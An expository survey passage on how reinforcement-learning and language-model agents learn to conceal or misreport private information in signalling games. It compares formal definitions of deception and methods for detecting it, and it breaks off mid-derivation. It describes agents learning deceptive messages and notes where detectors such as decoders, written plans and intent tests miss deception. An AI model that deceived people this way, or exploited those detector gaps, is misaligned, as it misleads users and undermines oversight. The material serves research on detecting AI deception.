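# How learning agents come to conceal and misreport private information in communication games

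## Private observations, messages and learning: the basic setting

In a communication game, agents hold different information and can send one another messages before they act. Economists use such games to study job applications and advertising, biologists use them to study how animals display their strength, and computer scientists use them to study software agents that learn by trial and error. In all three fields, the informed party sometimes gains by withholding information or sending a misleading message. An agent that adjusts its behaviour only to earn more reward can learn to do this without being programmed to, if the rewards favour it. Researchers can also produce deception deliberately, by rewarding it directly or by prompting a language model to deceive. Those experiments show what a system can do, but not what it would learn from ordinary rewards.

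The general model is the partially observable game, in which each agent sees only part of the situation. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) defines a version with a message channel. At each time step, the world is in one of finitely many states. Each agent receives a private, partial observation of the state, along with the messages the others sent at the previous step. It then chooses an action and a message, each from its own fixed set. The agents' joint actions determine each agent's individual reward and, with some randomness, the next state. Messages don't directly affect the reward or the next state, so they matter only through what other agents do after receiving them.

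An agent's policy, or strategy, is a rule that turns everything it has seen and done into probabilities for its next action and message. A lone agent can summarise its history as a set of probabilities over the states of the world. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains why this summary is not enough once there are two agents. Each agent must also predict what the other will do, which depends on observations that the agent making the prediction has not seen.

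Most of the theory uses a much smaller game with one sender and one receiver. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) defines the game by a set of states, a prior probability for each state (known to both players), a set of messages, a set of actions, and a payoff to each player for every combination of state and action. The state is drawn at random. The sender sees it and sends a message, and the receiver sees only the message before acting. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own.

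### A game with two states

Garrido-Merchán gives an example small enough to solve in one's head. The state is A or B, each with probability one half. The sender has two messages, m₁ and m₂, and the receiver has two actions, a and b. The receiver earns 1 when its action matches the state and 0 otherwise, and in the original game the sender earns the same. The last column below shows a changed game in which the sender earns more when the receiver chooses a, whatever the state.

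| State | Receiver's action | Receiver earns | Sender earns (shared interests) | Sender earns (changed game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the players share interests, the sender sends m₁ in state A and m₂ in state B, and the receiver answers m₁ with a and m₂ with b. Both players then earn 1 every time, compared with an average of 0.5 from guessing, and neither can do better by deviating. This is a separating equilibrium, in which every state gets its own message. The swapped code, with m₂ for A and m₁ for B, works equally well. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, which works as long as the employer understands the code. A message in these games gets its meaning from how it is used,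 so a sender misreports by sending, in one state, the message that receivers have come to associate with another.

The same game also has an equilibrium in which the players communicate nothing, called a babbling equilibrium. If the sender chooses its messages without regard to the state, the receiver gains nothing by using them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to choose them carefully. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, shows that a babbling equilibrium exists whenever messages don't directly affect payoffs and the game has any equilibrium, even if the two players want exactly the same thing. In a similar case, the pooling equilibrium, the sender uses the same message in every state. With three or more states there can also be partial pooling, where some states share a message and others do not. Farrell and Rabin regard babbling as absurd between people who share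 a language and have no reason to lie, but learning agents that start out with random messages share no language, so they could end up babbling.

In the changed game, if the receiver trusts the code, a sender in state B earns 0 by sending m₂ and 1 by sending m₁, so truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium. No other informative arrangement is an equilibrium either. If one message made A the more likely state and the other made B more likely, the receiver would answer the first with a and the second with b, and the sender would then never send the second. Sobel states the general rule that messages with no direct effect on payoffs cannot change what the receiver does in equilibrium if the sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same order in every state. When interests conflict only partly, the sender can still convey some coarse information.

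The sender can lose from this too. In Farrell and Rabin's example, an employer, Rayco, must place an applicant, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job, and her ability is high or low with equal probability. Sally earns 2 in the demanding job regardless of her ability. In the undemanding job she earns 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. Rayco earns 1 for putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 for putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing for a mismatch. Because Sally would always claim high ability, Rayco ignores her claim and assigns her the undemanding job, which earns it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding job. Sally then averages 0.5. If she could commit to telling the truth, she would average 1.5 and Rayco would average 2.

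### What the receiver should believe

A receiver's belief is the probability it assigns to each state after seeing a message. In equilibrium, Sobel explains, the sender uses only messages that are best for it given how the receiver responds, and the receiver takes only actions that are best for it given its belief. The belief in turn has to agree with how the sender actually behaves, by Bayes' rule:

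P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

Suppose the sender always sends m₁ in state A, and in state B sends m₁ half the time and m₂ the other half. Message m₁ is then sent with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the probability of state A given m₁ is 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. Message m₂ is sent only in state B, so a receiver who gets it can be certain of the state. The receiver still does best to answer m₁ with a, but that answer will now be wrong one time in three.

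In the changed game the process continues, because a sender in state B still earns more from m₁ than from m₂ and so gains by sending m₁ more often. If it sends m₁ every time, the probability of A given m₁ falls to one half, the same as before the receiver saw any message. When misreporting works only because receivers trust a message, universal misreporting removes their reason to trust it.

Bayes' rule can't determine what the receiver should believe after a message that the sender never uses, since applying it would mean dividing by zero. Theorists therefore add assumptions to cover these messages. One standard approach, sequential equilibrium, allows any belief after an unused message in a game like this, as long as the receiver acts sensibly on it. A learning agent handles this case more crudely, responding to a message it has never received with whatever its initial settings happen to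 produce.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and cues

The messages so far have been cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect the sender's payoff, commit no one to anything, and can't be verified. A costly signal does directly affect the sender's payoff. Sobel's standard example is Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers get schooling to show employers their ability. The argument depends on schooling being easier for them than for less able workers.

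Message costs can restore honesty in the changed two-state game. Let m₁ cost the sender 0.5 in state A and 1.5 in state B, and let m₂ be free. If the receiver answers m₁ with a, a sender in state A nets 0.5 from m₁ and 0 from m₂, so it sends m₁. In state B the sender would net −0.5 from m₁, so it sends m₂. Truth-telling is an equilibrium again. It requires m₁ to cost at most 1 in state A and at least 1 in state B. A flat cost of 0.5 in both states would fail because m₁ would remain profitable in state B. Even in the truthful equilibrium, the sender in state A earns only half of what it would have earned had the receiver known the state.

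Some messages are available only in some states. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she is at least as skilled as her playing shows, but not that she is no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Evidence of this kind prevents overstatement but not understatement.

Agents also reveal things without sending any message. Biologists distinguish signals from cues. Under a definition they use, given in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, a signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of those effects, and that works because the response evolved as well. A cue informs others only as a by-product. The distinction carries over to artificial agents if training takes the place of evolution. An agent that walks straight to food only it can see gives a cue to anyone watching. If the watchers then follow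 and eat some of the food, the agent may learn to take a detour, and its route is then shaped by its effect on what others conclude. A cue can also develop into a signal through exaggeration. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts from traits that increase with an animal's quality for reasons unrelated to communication. Receivers can use such a trait as a cue of quality, and the model addresses when the trait then grows into an exaggerated and costly signal.

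### How the agents learn

A simple learning agent does none of the reasoning above. It tries things and keeps what pays. In Q-learning, the agent stores an estimated value Q for each choice in each situation, and after every round it moves the estimate for the choice it made a little towards the reward r that it received. For a sender that sees state s and sends message m in a one-round game, the rule is

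Q(s, m) ← Q(s, m) + α [r − Q(s, m)]

where the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimate moves. In longer games the target also includes the estimated value of whatever situation comes next. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), which puts a Q-learning sender into a cheap talk game, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and to how little it needs to know in advance about payoffs. The rule does not itself determine how the agent picks its messages. A common supplement is the softmax or Boltzmann rule, which favours choices with higher estimates but still tries the others now and then. A parameter called the temperature controls how often.

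In the changed game, a Q-learning sender facing a receiver that trusts the code can learn to misreport after two rewarded trials. Suppose its estimates for both messages in state B start at 0, and α is 0.1. Two trials of m₁, each with a reward of 1, raise that message's estimate to 0.1 and then to 0.19, while unrewarded trials of m₂ leave its estimate at 0. With a temperature of 0.1, the softmax rule then picks m₁ in state B about 87% of the time. The calculation doesn't include whether a message is true or what the receiver believes.

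Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of choices directly, without a table of values, so that choices followed by higher reward become more likely. Eccles and colleagues trained the sender and receiver in one of their experiments with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. Cross-learning applies the same idea with an even simpler rule. After a choice with probability p earns a payoff u between 0 and 1, its new probability is p + αu(1 − p). If α is 0.1, the probability of a message that earns 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and then to 0.595 if the message earns 1 again.

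Evolutionary selection can change a population without any agent learning during its life, because agents that earn more leave more copies. The standard model is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In state B of the changed game, again with trusting receivers, misreporting senders earn 1 and truthful senders earn 0. If x is the share of misreporters, it therefore grows at the rate x(1 − x), rising from 1% to 99% in about nine units of time.

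Garrido-Merchán sets out a theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin that, as its step size shrinks, cross-learning follows the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. This is a good reason to read experiments on evolved populations and reinforcement learners together. The match is only approximate, because real learners take steps of finite size and softmax exploration adds a pull towards random behaviour that works much like mutation.

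In self-play, agents train against one another or against copies of themselves. Garrido-Merchán warns that the resulting scores describe the pair of policies, not either policy alone. A sender that reliably misleads the receiver it trained with may have found a weakness specific to that receiver.

### Why each learner faces a moving target

If every other agent keeps its policy fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and solving it yields a best response to the others. When all the agents learn at once, the problem is no longer an ordinary single-agent one, because the reward for a given message depends on how receivers currently react to it, and their reactions change as they learn. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it records how earlier versions of the other agents behaved.

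The changed game goes through the whole sequence. While the receiver trusts m₁, a sender in state B learns to send it. As the sender does this more often, m₁ becomes a weaker guide to the state, and the receiver's reward for trusting it falls. Once the receiver stops responding to messages, the sender earns the same reward from either message, so it has no incentive to become more or less truthful. Measurements of misreporting would therefore differ between early and late training.

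Researchers have tried several ways to make learning more stable. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) compares independent Q-learners with a sender and receiver that take turns learning, with one staying fixed for a set number of episodes while the other updates. It also includes a receiver that models the sender and calculates the probability of each state from the message. This is the Bayesian calculation above, using learned estimates.

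Learners can also fail to communicate when communication would benefit them all. Eccles and colleagues report that agents with identical rewards often never start using the channel. They trace this to tasks that have a single best policy without communication, since a receiver in such a task should keep ignoring messages that are only slightly better than random. Suppose state A in the shared-interest game has probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, so that an uninformed receiver always plays a. If the sender uses the right message with the same probability q in both states, m₂ makes B more likely than A only when 0.3q > 0.7(1 − q), or q > 0.7. The receiver gains nothing by listening until q passes that threshold. A silent or meaningless channel is therefore poor evidence of concealment, because agents with no reason to conceal anything can end up with one too.

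### Measuring what a message reveals

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the state. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, which for a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For state S and message M,

I(S; M) = H(M) − H(M | S)

where H(M | S) is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who already knows the state. The quantity is symmetric, so it equally measures what the message reveals about the state. In the two-state game with equal priors, let the sender send the message that fits the state with the same probability in A and in B. Both messages are then equally common and H(M) is 1 bit.

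| Sender tells the truth | H(M \| S) | Mutual information | Receiver's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 75% of the time | 0.811 | 0.189 bits | 75% |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 0 | 50% |

As the sender becomes less truthful, the information in its messages falls much faster than the receiver's success. When the sender tells the truth 75% of the time, the receiver keeps half of its advantage over guessing, even though the messages carry less than a fifth of the original information.

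How much information the messages carry also depends on how the errors are distributed across the states. The sender in the earlier Bayes calculation, which was always truthful in state A and truthful half the time in B, also tells the truth 75% of the time overall and leaves the receiver with a 75% success rate. But its messages carry 0.311 bits, because m₂ remains completely reliable.

Mutual information does not measure honesty. A sender that always used the wrong message would score a full bit, and a receiver that had learned this could decode the messages perfectly. A high score also doesn't show whether the receiver uses the messages, so Eccles and colleagues separately measure how much the receiver's actions depend on them. Detecting misreporting also requires knowing what receivers currently take each message to mean.

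## What counts as deception, and whether it can persist at equilibrium

A misreport need not deceive anyone, since receivers may see through it, and a sender can deceive without misreporting. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, therefore defines lying and deception separately. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false, however anyone interprets it. Deception depends on how the message affects the receiver's beliefs. If all sellers exaggerate and all buyers discount what they hear, the sellers lie but the buyers still end up with accurate beliefs. Learning agents often invent codes that have no accepted meaning outside the game, so it is hard to say whether the agents are lying. The concept of deception is easier to apply, but its definitions disagree about cases that come up constantly in experiments.

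### Definitions that need no mind

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give two reasons to loosen this definition. First, a signal may change how likely someone thinks something is without producing an outright belief, as when a large poker bet creates just enough doubt to make an opponent fold. Second, some animals mislead others without being able to form intentions about anyone's beliefs.

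The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that covers both cases. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and gains at the receiver's expense, compared with what each would get if the receiver knew the state.

Fallis and Lewis test this on one of Skyrms's own games, which they retell as a story about mating. A female is one of three equally common types and knows which one she is, and the male chooses where to mate. Each cell gives the female's payoff and then the male's.

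| Female's type | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females both send m₁ and aquatic females send m₂. A male who receives m₁ does best to choose the beach. An amphibious female who sends m₁ deceives him by Skyrms's definition, because her signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2 and she gains at his expense. She earns 10 and he earns 8, whereas she would earn 2 and he would earn 10 if he knew her type.

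Fallis and Lewis disagree, because the male has only ruled out a false possibility. They compare him to someone who turns over one of three cups, finds no ball, and now gives each of the other two a probability of one half. That person has learned something, even though the probability of one wrong cup went up. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, since people tell white lies for the listener's benefit.

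Under their revised definition, deception can still occur in this game if the females mix their messages. Suppose terrestrial females send m₁ with probability 7/9 and m₂ otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send m₃. A male who receives m₁ then believes the female is terrestrial with probability 7/9 and amphibious with probability 2/9. If she is in fact amphibious, the message has misled him, because it lowered the probability he assigns to her true type from 1/3 to 2/9 and raised the probability he assigns to a false one to 7/9. He still goes to the beach, where he gets 8, against about 7.8 on land, and he also goes there after m₂. Every female gets the maximum of 10. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

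Fallis and Lewis also require the sender's gain to explain why it keeps sending the signal. They construct a game in which a misleading message earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the state, so the message counts as deceptive under Skyrms's definition. But another message, which misleads nobody, would earn the sender 12, and 4 is below its average of 4.5 in that state. Selection would make the misleading message rarer, so its use may be an accident. For a reinforcement learner, the equivalent check is whether training makes a misleading message more frequent or the message is left over from random exploration.

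A message can be deceptive in this functional sense without being exploitative. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez looks for a fair compromise in the mating game and takes the midpoint between the best outcomes achievable for each side, where the female averages 7.3 and the male 9.3. In one implementation, 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious females send a message that leads to the beach. The message misleads the male when an amphibious female sends it, by both Skyrms's standard and the revised one. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation, since the overall arrangement balances the two sides' interests. However, the midpoint is not an equilibrium, so self-interested learners would have no reason to stay there.

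### A definition that needs intent

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues keep intention in the definition of deception but describe belief and intention in terms of behaviour, so that the definition can apply to software. They use structural causal games, which represent a game as a graph whose arrows show what influences each decision and payoff. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the conditions. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it.

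An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that it would have been content with the other policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Their example is a war game. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it either defends or retreats. The receiver sees this action but not the sender's type, and wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender earns 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. At equilibrium both types defend, and the receiver attacks only after a retreat. A weak sender earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating. It defends in order to prevent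 an attack, since it would retreat if the receiver were certain not to attack. The receiver holds off, as it would if it knew the sender was strong, but it would attack if it knew the sender was weak. The weak sender's behavior therefore meets all the conditions for deception.

By Fallis and Lewis's definition, however, the weak sender is only concealing its type. Both types defend, so defending leaves the probability of strength at 0.9, and a signal that changes no probabilities can't mislead. The mixed messages in the mating game are deceptive by this definition, because they move the male's probabilities away from the truth. But by the behavioural test, the female has not deceived him into believing she is terrestrial, because he goes to the beach, and he would choose land if he knew she was terrestrial.

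Under Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive in a given state if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, the beliefs after the deceptive message are a mixture of the beliefs after the other message and some beliefs that rule out the true state. The weak sender in the war game deceives by this standard too, because retreating would have revealed its weakness.

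### Silence, true statements, bluffs and errors

A true statement can mislead if receivers associate it with a state other than the actual one. Suppose half of all used cars are sound, and a seller can mention only that the car passed its last inspection. Sellers truthfully say this for 90% of sound cars and 30% of faulty ones. A buyer who hears it raises their estimate of the probability that the car is sound from 50% to 75%. If the car is faulty, the true statement has made the buyer's belief less accurate.

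The table applies each definition to this case and four others. It assumes that the sender gains by its behaviour and acts for that reason, except in the case of random error. It also assumes that the receiver loses and would have acted differently had it known the state.

| Case | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Ward and colleagues | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that usually calls at food finds some and stays silent | Deception | Deception | Deception | Deception |
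| An agent that never calls finds food and stays silent | No, beliefs don't move | No, beliefs don't move | Deception, if others act as though there were no food | Deception, if a call would have informed them |
| True statement about a faulty car | Deception | Deception | Deception | Deception, but not a lie |
| Large bet on a weak hand, and the opponent folds | Deception | Deception | Deception | Deception |
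| Random error turns a true message into a misleading one | Not if unsystematic | No, nothing reinforces it | No, the sender didn't intend it | Deception, on the formal definition |

The definitions disagree about whether permanent silence counts as deception because they use different baselines. Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis use what the receiver believed before the message. Sobel uses what it would have believed after a better message, and Ward and colleagues use what it would have done had it known the truth. An experiment that reports deception in agents that have merely stopped signalling relies on one of the last two baselines.

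### How a receiver with correct beliefs can still be misled

It is hard to see how a sender could deceive a receiver at equilibrium. The receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, using the sender's actual strategy, so when it assigns a probability of 70% to a state, that state is true 70% of the time. The receiver can also ignore the messages and take the action it would have taken without them. If messages have no direct effect on payoffs, its average payoff therefore can't be lower than it would be if it ignored them.

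Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. When the mimicry began, the flash made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Once the males have adapted, the flash raises the probability of a mate and of a predator by the same factor, and rules out only the possibility that neither is there. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, raises the question of whether the flash is still deceptive once receivers have taken the predators into account. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that it is not, but their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offers a new account of what a signal means, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

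However, the equilibrium argument is about averages, so a message can still mislead in particular states at equilibrium. In an example from Sahbane and colleagues, the sender sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the receiver bets on what it is. The sender normally earns something when the bet is correct. In one round in ten, which only the sender can identify, it would earn more if the receiver bet on the next number up (counting 0 as next after 2). If the sender reports the true number in normal rounds and the next one up in the others, and the receiver always bets on the reported number, neither can do better.

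The receiver wins 90% of its bets, compared with 33% if it guessed. In the other 10% of rounds, the message lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true number from 33% to 10%, so it bets wrongly. The receiver knows how often this happens but not in which rounds. The sender still deceives it in those rounds by the definitions of Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis, and Ward and colleagues. However, the case does not meet Sobel's formal condition. An honest report would have left a 10% probability on a third number, which the false report rules out, so the receiver's beliefs after the false report are not the kind of mixture he requires.

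Such deception can't be universal. If the receiver updates its probabilities correctly after a message, the new ones are at least as accurate as the old ones, on average over the states in which the sender uses that message and under any standard measure of accuracy. A message that misleads in some states must therefore inform in others. Skyrms had argued, against Kant's claim that universal lying would defeat itself, that a sender could deceive with every message at equilibrium. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) replies that the messages in his examples only leave receivers less well informed than they could have been.

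Sobel shows that two kinds of equilibrium contain no deception by his definition. In a separating equilibrium, the receiver always learns the state. If the receiver's beliefs don't depend on the message, as in babbling, no message can make them less accurate. Deception in equilibrium requires messages that convey some information about the state without fully revealing it. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) note in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* that full separation is impossible if the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrongly, because revealing the state would defeat the sender's purpose.

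### Bayesian persuasion

Economists who study Bayesian persuasion ask how much a sender can influence a receiver that perfectly understands the sender's policy. In the standard example, 30% of states are good and 70% are bad. The receiver earns 1 for accepting in a good state or rejecting in a bad one, and nothing otherwise, so it accepts if it thinks the probability of a good state is above one half. At exactly one half it is indifferent, and is usually assumed to accept. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver accepts.

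Let the sender always say "good" in good states, and say it falsely in a fraction x of bad ones. After hearing "good", the receiver's belief that the state is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least one half when x is at most 3/7. When x is exactly 3/7, the sender says "good" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all cases, and the receiver accepts in each of them.

| What the sender says in bad states | Belief after "good" | Receiver accepts | Receiver is right |
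|---|---|---|---|
| Always "bad" | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| "Good" in 3/7 of them | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Always "good" | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The sender gets twice as many acceptances as it would by telling the truth, and half of them are mistakes. The receiver is right 70% of the time, exactly as often as if it had ignored the messages and always rejected, so all the benefit of communication goes to the sender. A false "good" also raises the receiver's belief that the truth is good from 30% to 50%, so it is misleading in Fallis and Lewis's sense.

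Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the general problem. The sender can treat each message as a recommended action and choose π(a | s), the probability of recommending action a in state s, to maximise its own expected payoff. It must respect an obedience constraint, meaning that the receiver can't gain by switching from any recommended action a to another action a′:

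Σₛ P(s) π(a | s) [u(a, s) − u(a′, s)] ≥ 0

Here u is the receiver's payoff. In the example, the constraint on the "accept" recommendation is 0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0, so the largest possible x is again 3/7.

The result depends on commitment. The sender must choose its policy before it sees the state and then stick to it, and the receiver must know the policy. Without commitment, the sender would say "good" in every bad state and the receiver would stop accepting, as in the changed two-state game.

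Learning agents make no promises, but Li and colleagues argue that long interaction can have a similar effect to a promise, because each side learns the other's strategy. This requires the sender to learn how its overall rate of false messages affects the receiver's trust. The simple Q-learner described earlier doesn't learn this, so its rate of false messages would rise past 3/7 and the receiver would stop trusting it.

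### Receivers that lose on average

The guarantee that messages can't hurt the receiver on average fails when the receiver's beliefs don't match the sender's actual strategy. This can happen when the receiver stops learning. If the receiver in the persuasion example trained with an honest sender and then stopped updating, a new sender could say "good" every time. The receiver would always accept and be right only 30% of the time, compared with 70% if it ignored the messages. Many experiments freeze the receiver to keep training simple. Sahbane and colleagues also do this, but trusting the sender remains the receiver's best policy in their games because the sender seldom gains by deceiving it.

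A receiver that does learn may still be too slow. The first *Photinus* males to meet the mimics were responding to a flash that had always meant a mate for their species. Similarly, whenever the sender changes its code, a reinforcement learner loses reward until its estimates catch up.

Receivers may also know how senders behave in general but not which sender they are facing. Fallis and Lewis discuss a definition of deception based on this problem, from *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016). Under this definition, an individual deceives if it uses a signal differently from the population and benefits from doing so. For example, if most agents call only where there is food, one that calls elsewhere can mislead receivers who are correct about callers as a group.

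Limited reasoning has a similar effect. In *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), agents have a correct but coarse understanding of their opponents' strategies, and a deceiver can exploit the missing detail. Ettinger and Jehiel later tested the idea on people, using a game described in the 2019 version of their paper on the experiment. A sender reports on the state in each of twenty periods, one of which counts for more than the others. After each period, the receiver learns whether the report was true. Some senders are machines that always tell the truth, and the rest are people who want the receiver to make mistakes.

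Suppose a receiver knows that hostile senders lie half the time overall, but not that they save their lies for the important period. To this receiver, an honest machine seems 512 times as likely as a hostile person to send nine true reports in a row. If hostile senders in fact tell the truth until the important period, nine true reports before it are no evidence of honesty.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) found that about 25% of the time, hostile senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic earned more on average than the other strategies observed. Most receivers showed no caution at the key period if they had not yet caught the sender in a lie. Standard equilibrium theory did not predict these results, but a model in which three quarters of people reason coarsely fit them well. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) studies the same kind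 of vulnerability to deception in artificial agents that differ in how deeply they model one another, and notes that a deceiver also has to avoid detection.

### How experimenters measure deception

The simplest measures of deception compare messages with states. Pawlick and colleagues define a deceptive message as one that disagrees with the state, and experimenters can count such messages when messages have an agreed meaning. The count includes exaggerations that every receiver discounts, and it is useless for codes that agents invent. Sobel proves that in cheap talk with a shared language, the messages in any equilibrium where they affect actions can be relabeled to give another equilibrium, in which the sender lies but the same actions follow in the same states.

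Mutual information doesn't depend on labels, but it can't show whose interests the channel serves. Martínez compares the female's favourite equilibrium in the mating game with the male's favourite. Both transmit 0.92 bits from her type to his choice of place, although she averages 10 in her favourite and 4.7 in his.

Another approach is to change the message while holding the situation fixed and see whether the receiver acts differently. This shows whether a message has influence, but it can't distinguish truthful messages from misleading ones, since both can have equally large effects. It also misses the mixed messages in the mating game, which distort the male's beliefs without changing where he goes. An experiment on conflicting interests tests for manipulation by comparing the receiver's payoff with and without the channel, but a receiver that does better overall with the channel may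 still have been misled in some states.

Measures of the listener's beliefs come closest to the definitions of deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared five measures in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, using conversations between language models, such as one between a house seller and a buyer. A third model judged the conversations or estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were.

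| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of statements the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | Judge's average score from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements containing false information | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the changes in the listener's beliefs | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up, per statement | 0.79 |

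Falsehood count misses true statements that mislead. Deceptive regret rises even when the listener learns something true. If a buyer's belief that a house has a garage goes from 0.5 to 0.9, regret rises by 0.4 whether or not the house has one. Belief misalignment changes by +0.4 if there is no garage and −0.4 if there is. With 60 conversations, belief misalignment's lead over regret is too small to mean much.

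Belief misalignment has its own faults. It adds up errors across the features of the house, so correcting the buyer about one can cancel out misleading them about another. Abdulhai and colleagues also assume a naive listener, who believes that whatever the speaker states is very probably true. This listener's belief about a feature doesn't change if the speaker never mentions it, so concealment scores zero. The score also overstates the error of a listener who expects exaggeration.

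When agents invent their own code, experimenters can train a decoder, a separate program that predicts the state from the message. They train it on messages from a period when the agents had no reason to deceive. If the decoder later predicts the wrong state with confidence, the sender may be misreporting, and if it can no longer predict the state at all, the sender may be concealing it. Researchers have used decoders this way with neural network agents. But the decoder is a receiver that has stopped learning. Codes can drift for harmless reasons, and if the sender and receiver move to a new code together, their messages will look deceptive to a decoder trained only on the old one.

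With language-model agents, researchers can also compare the plan an agent writes in private with the message it then sends. A plan to mislead, followed by a misleading message, is more direct evidence of intent than a false message alone. The absence of such a plan is little evidence that the agent didn't intend to mislead, because the written plan may leave out whatever actually determined the message.

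Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a test of intent that doesn't rely on what the agent writes. The experimenter fixes the receiver's decision and checks whether the sender would then switch to an honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues automated this test for their two games by checking every possible setting. They acknowledge that this may be intractable in larger problems, where the program might have to sample settings and could miss the rare ones in which the sender deceives.

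## How conflict of interest limits what an agent reveals

A sender that wants the same action in every state can convey nothing in equilibrium, while one that fully shares the receiver's interests can convey everything. Most conflicts lie in between. A car dealer, for example, may want a buyer to overrate a car a little, but not so much that the buyer returns it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled such a sender in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In equilibrium, it reports only a range in which the state lies, and the ranges get fewer and wider as the conflict grows.

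### Why a biased sender reports in ranges

In the standard version of the model, the state ω can be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then chooses a number a. The receiver loses (a − ω)² and the sender loses (a − ω − b)², so the receiver wants to choose ω, while the sender wants the receiver to choose ω + b. The bias b is the difference between their preferred choices.

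Exact reports can't last when the sender's bias, b, is above zero. If the receiver believed every report, a sender in state 0.4 with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.45. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.05, the sender would report 0.5 instead, and the receiver would have to subtract even more.

Reporting a range can remove this temptation because it makes small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into N intervals, with cut points 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1, and reports only which interval contains the state. After hearing interval j, the receiver's best action is the midpoint of that interval, a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2.

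A sender whose state lies exactly on a cut point has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If it strictly preferred the higher one, senders with slightly lower states would prefer it too and would start to misreport. The sender at t_j wants the action t_j + b, so it is indifferent when that point is halfway between the two actions on offer:

t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

Substituting the midpoints for the actions, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) do in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gives

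t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. The sender is always tempted to overstate, so low reports can be fairly precise, while high reports have to be vague to be believable. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the N lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

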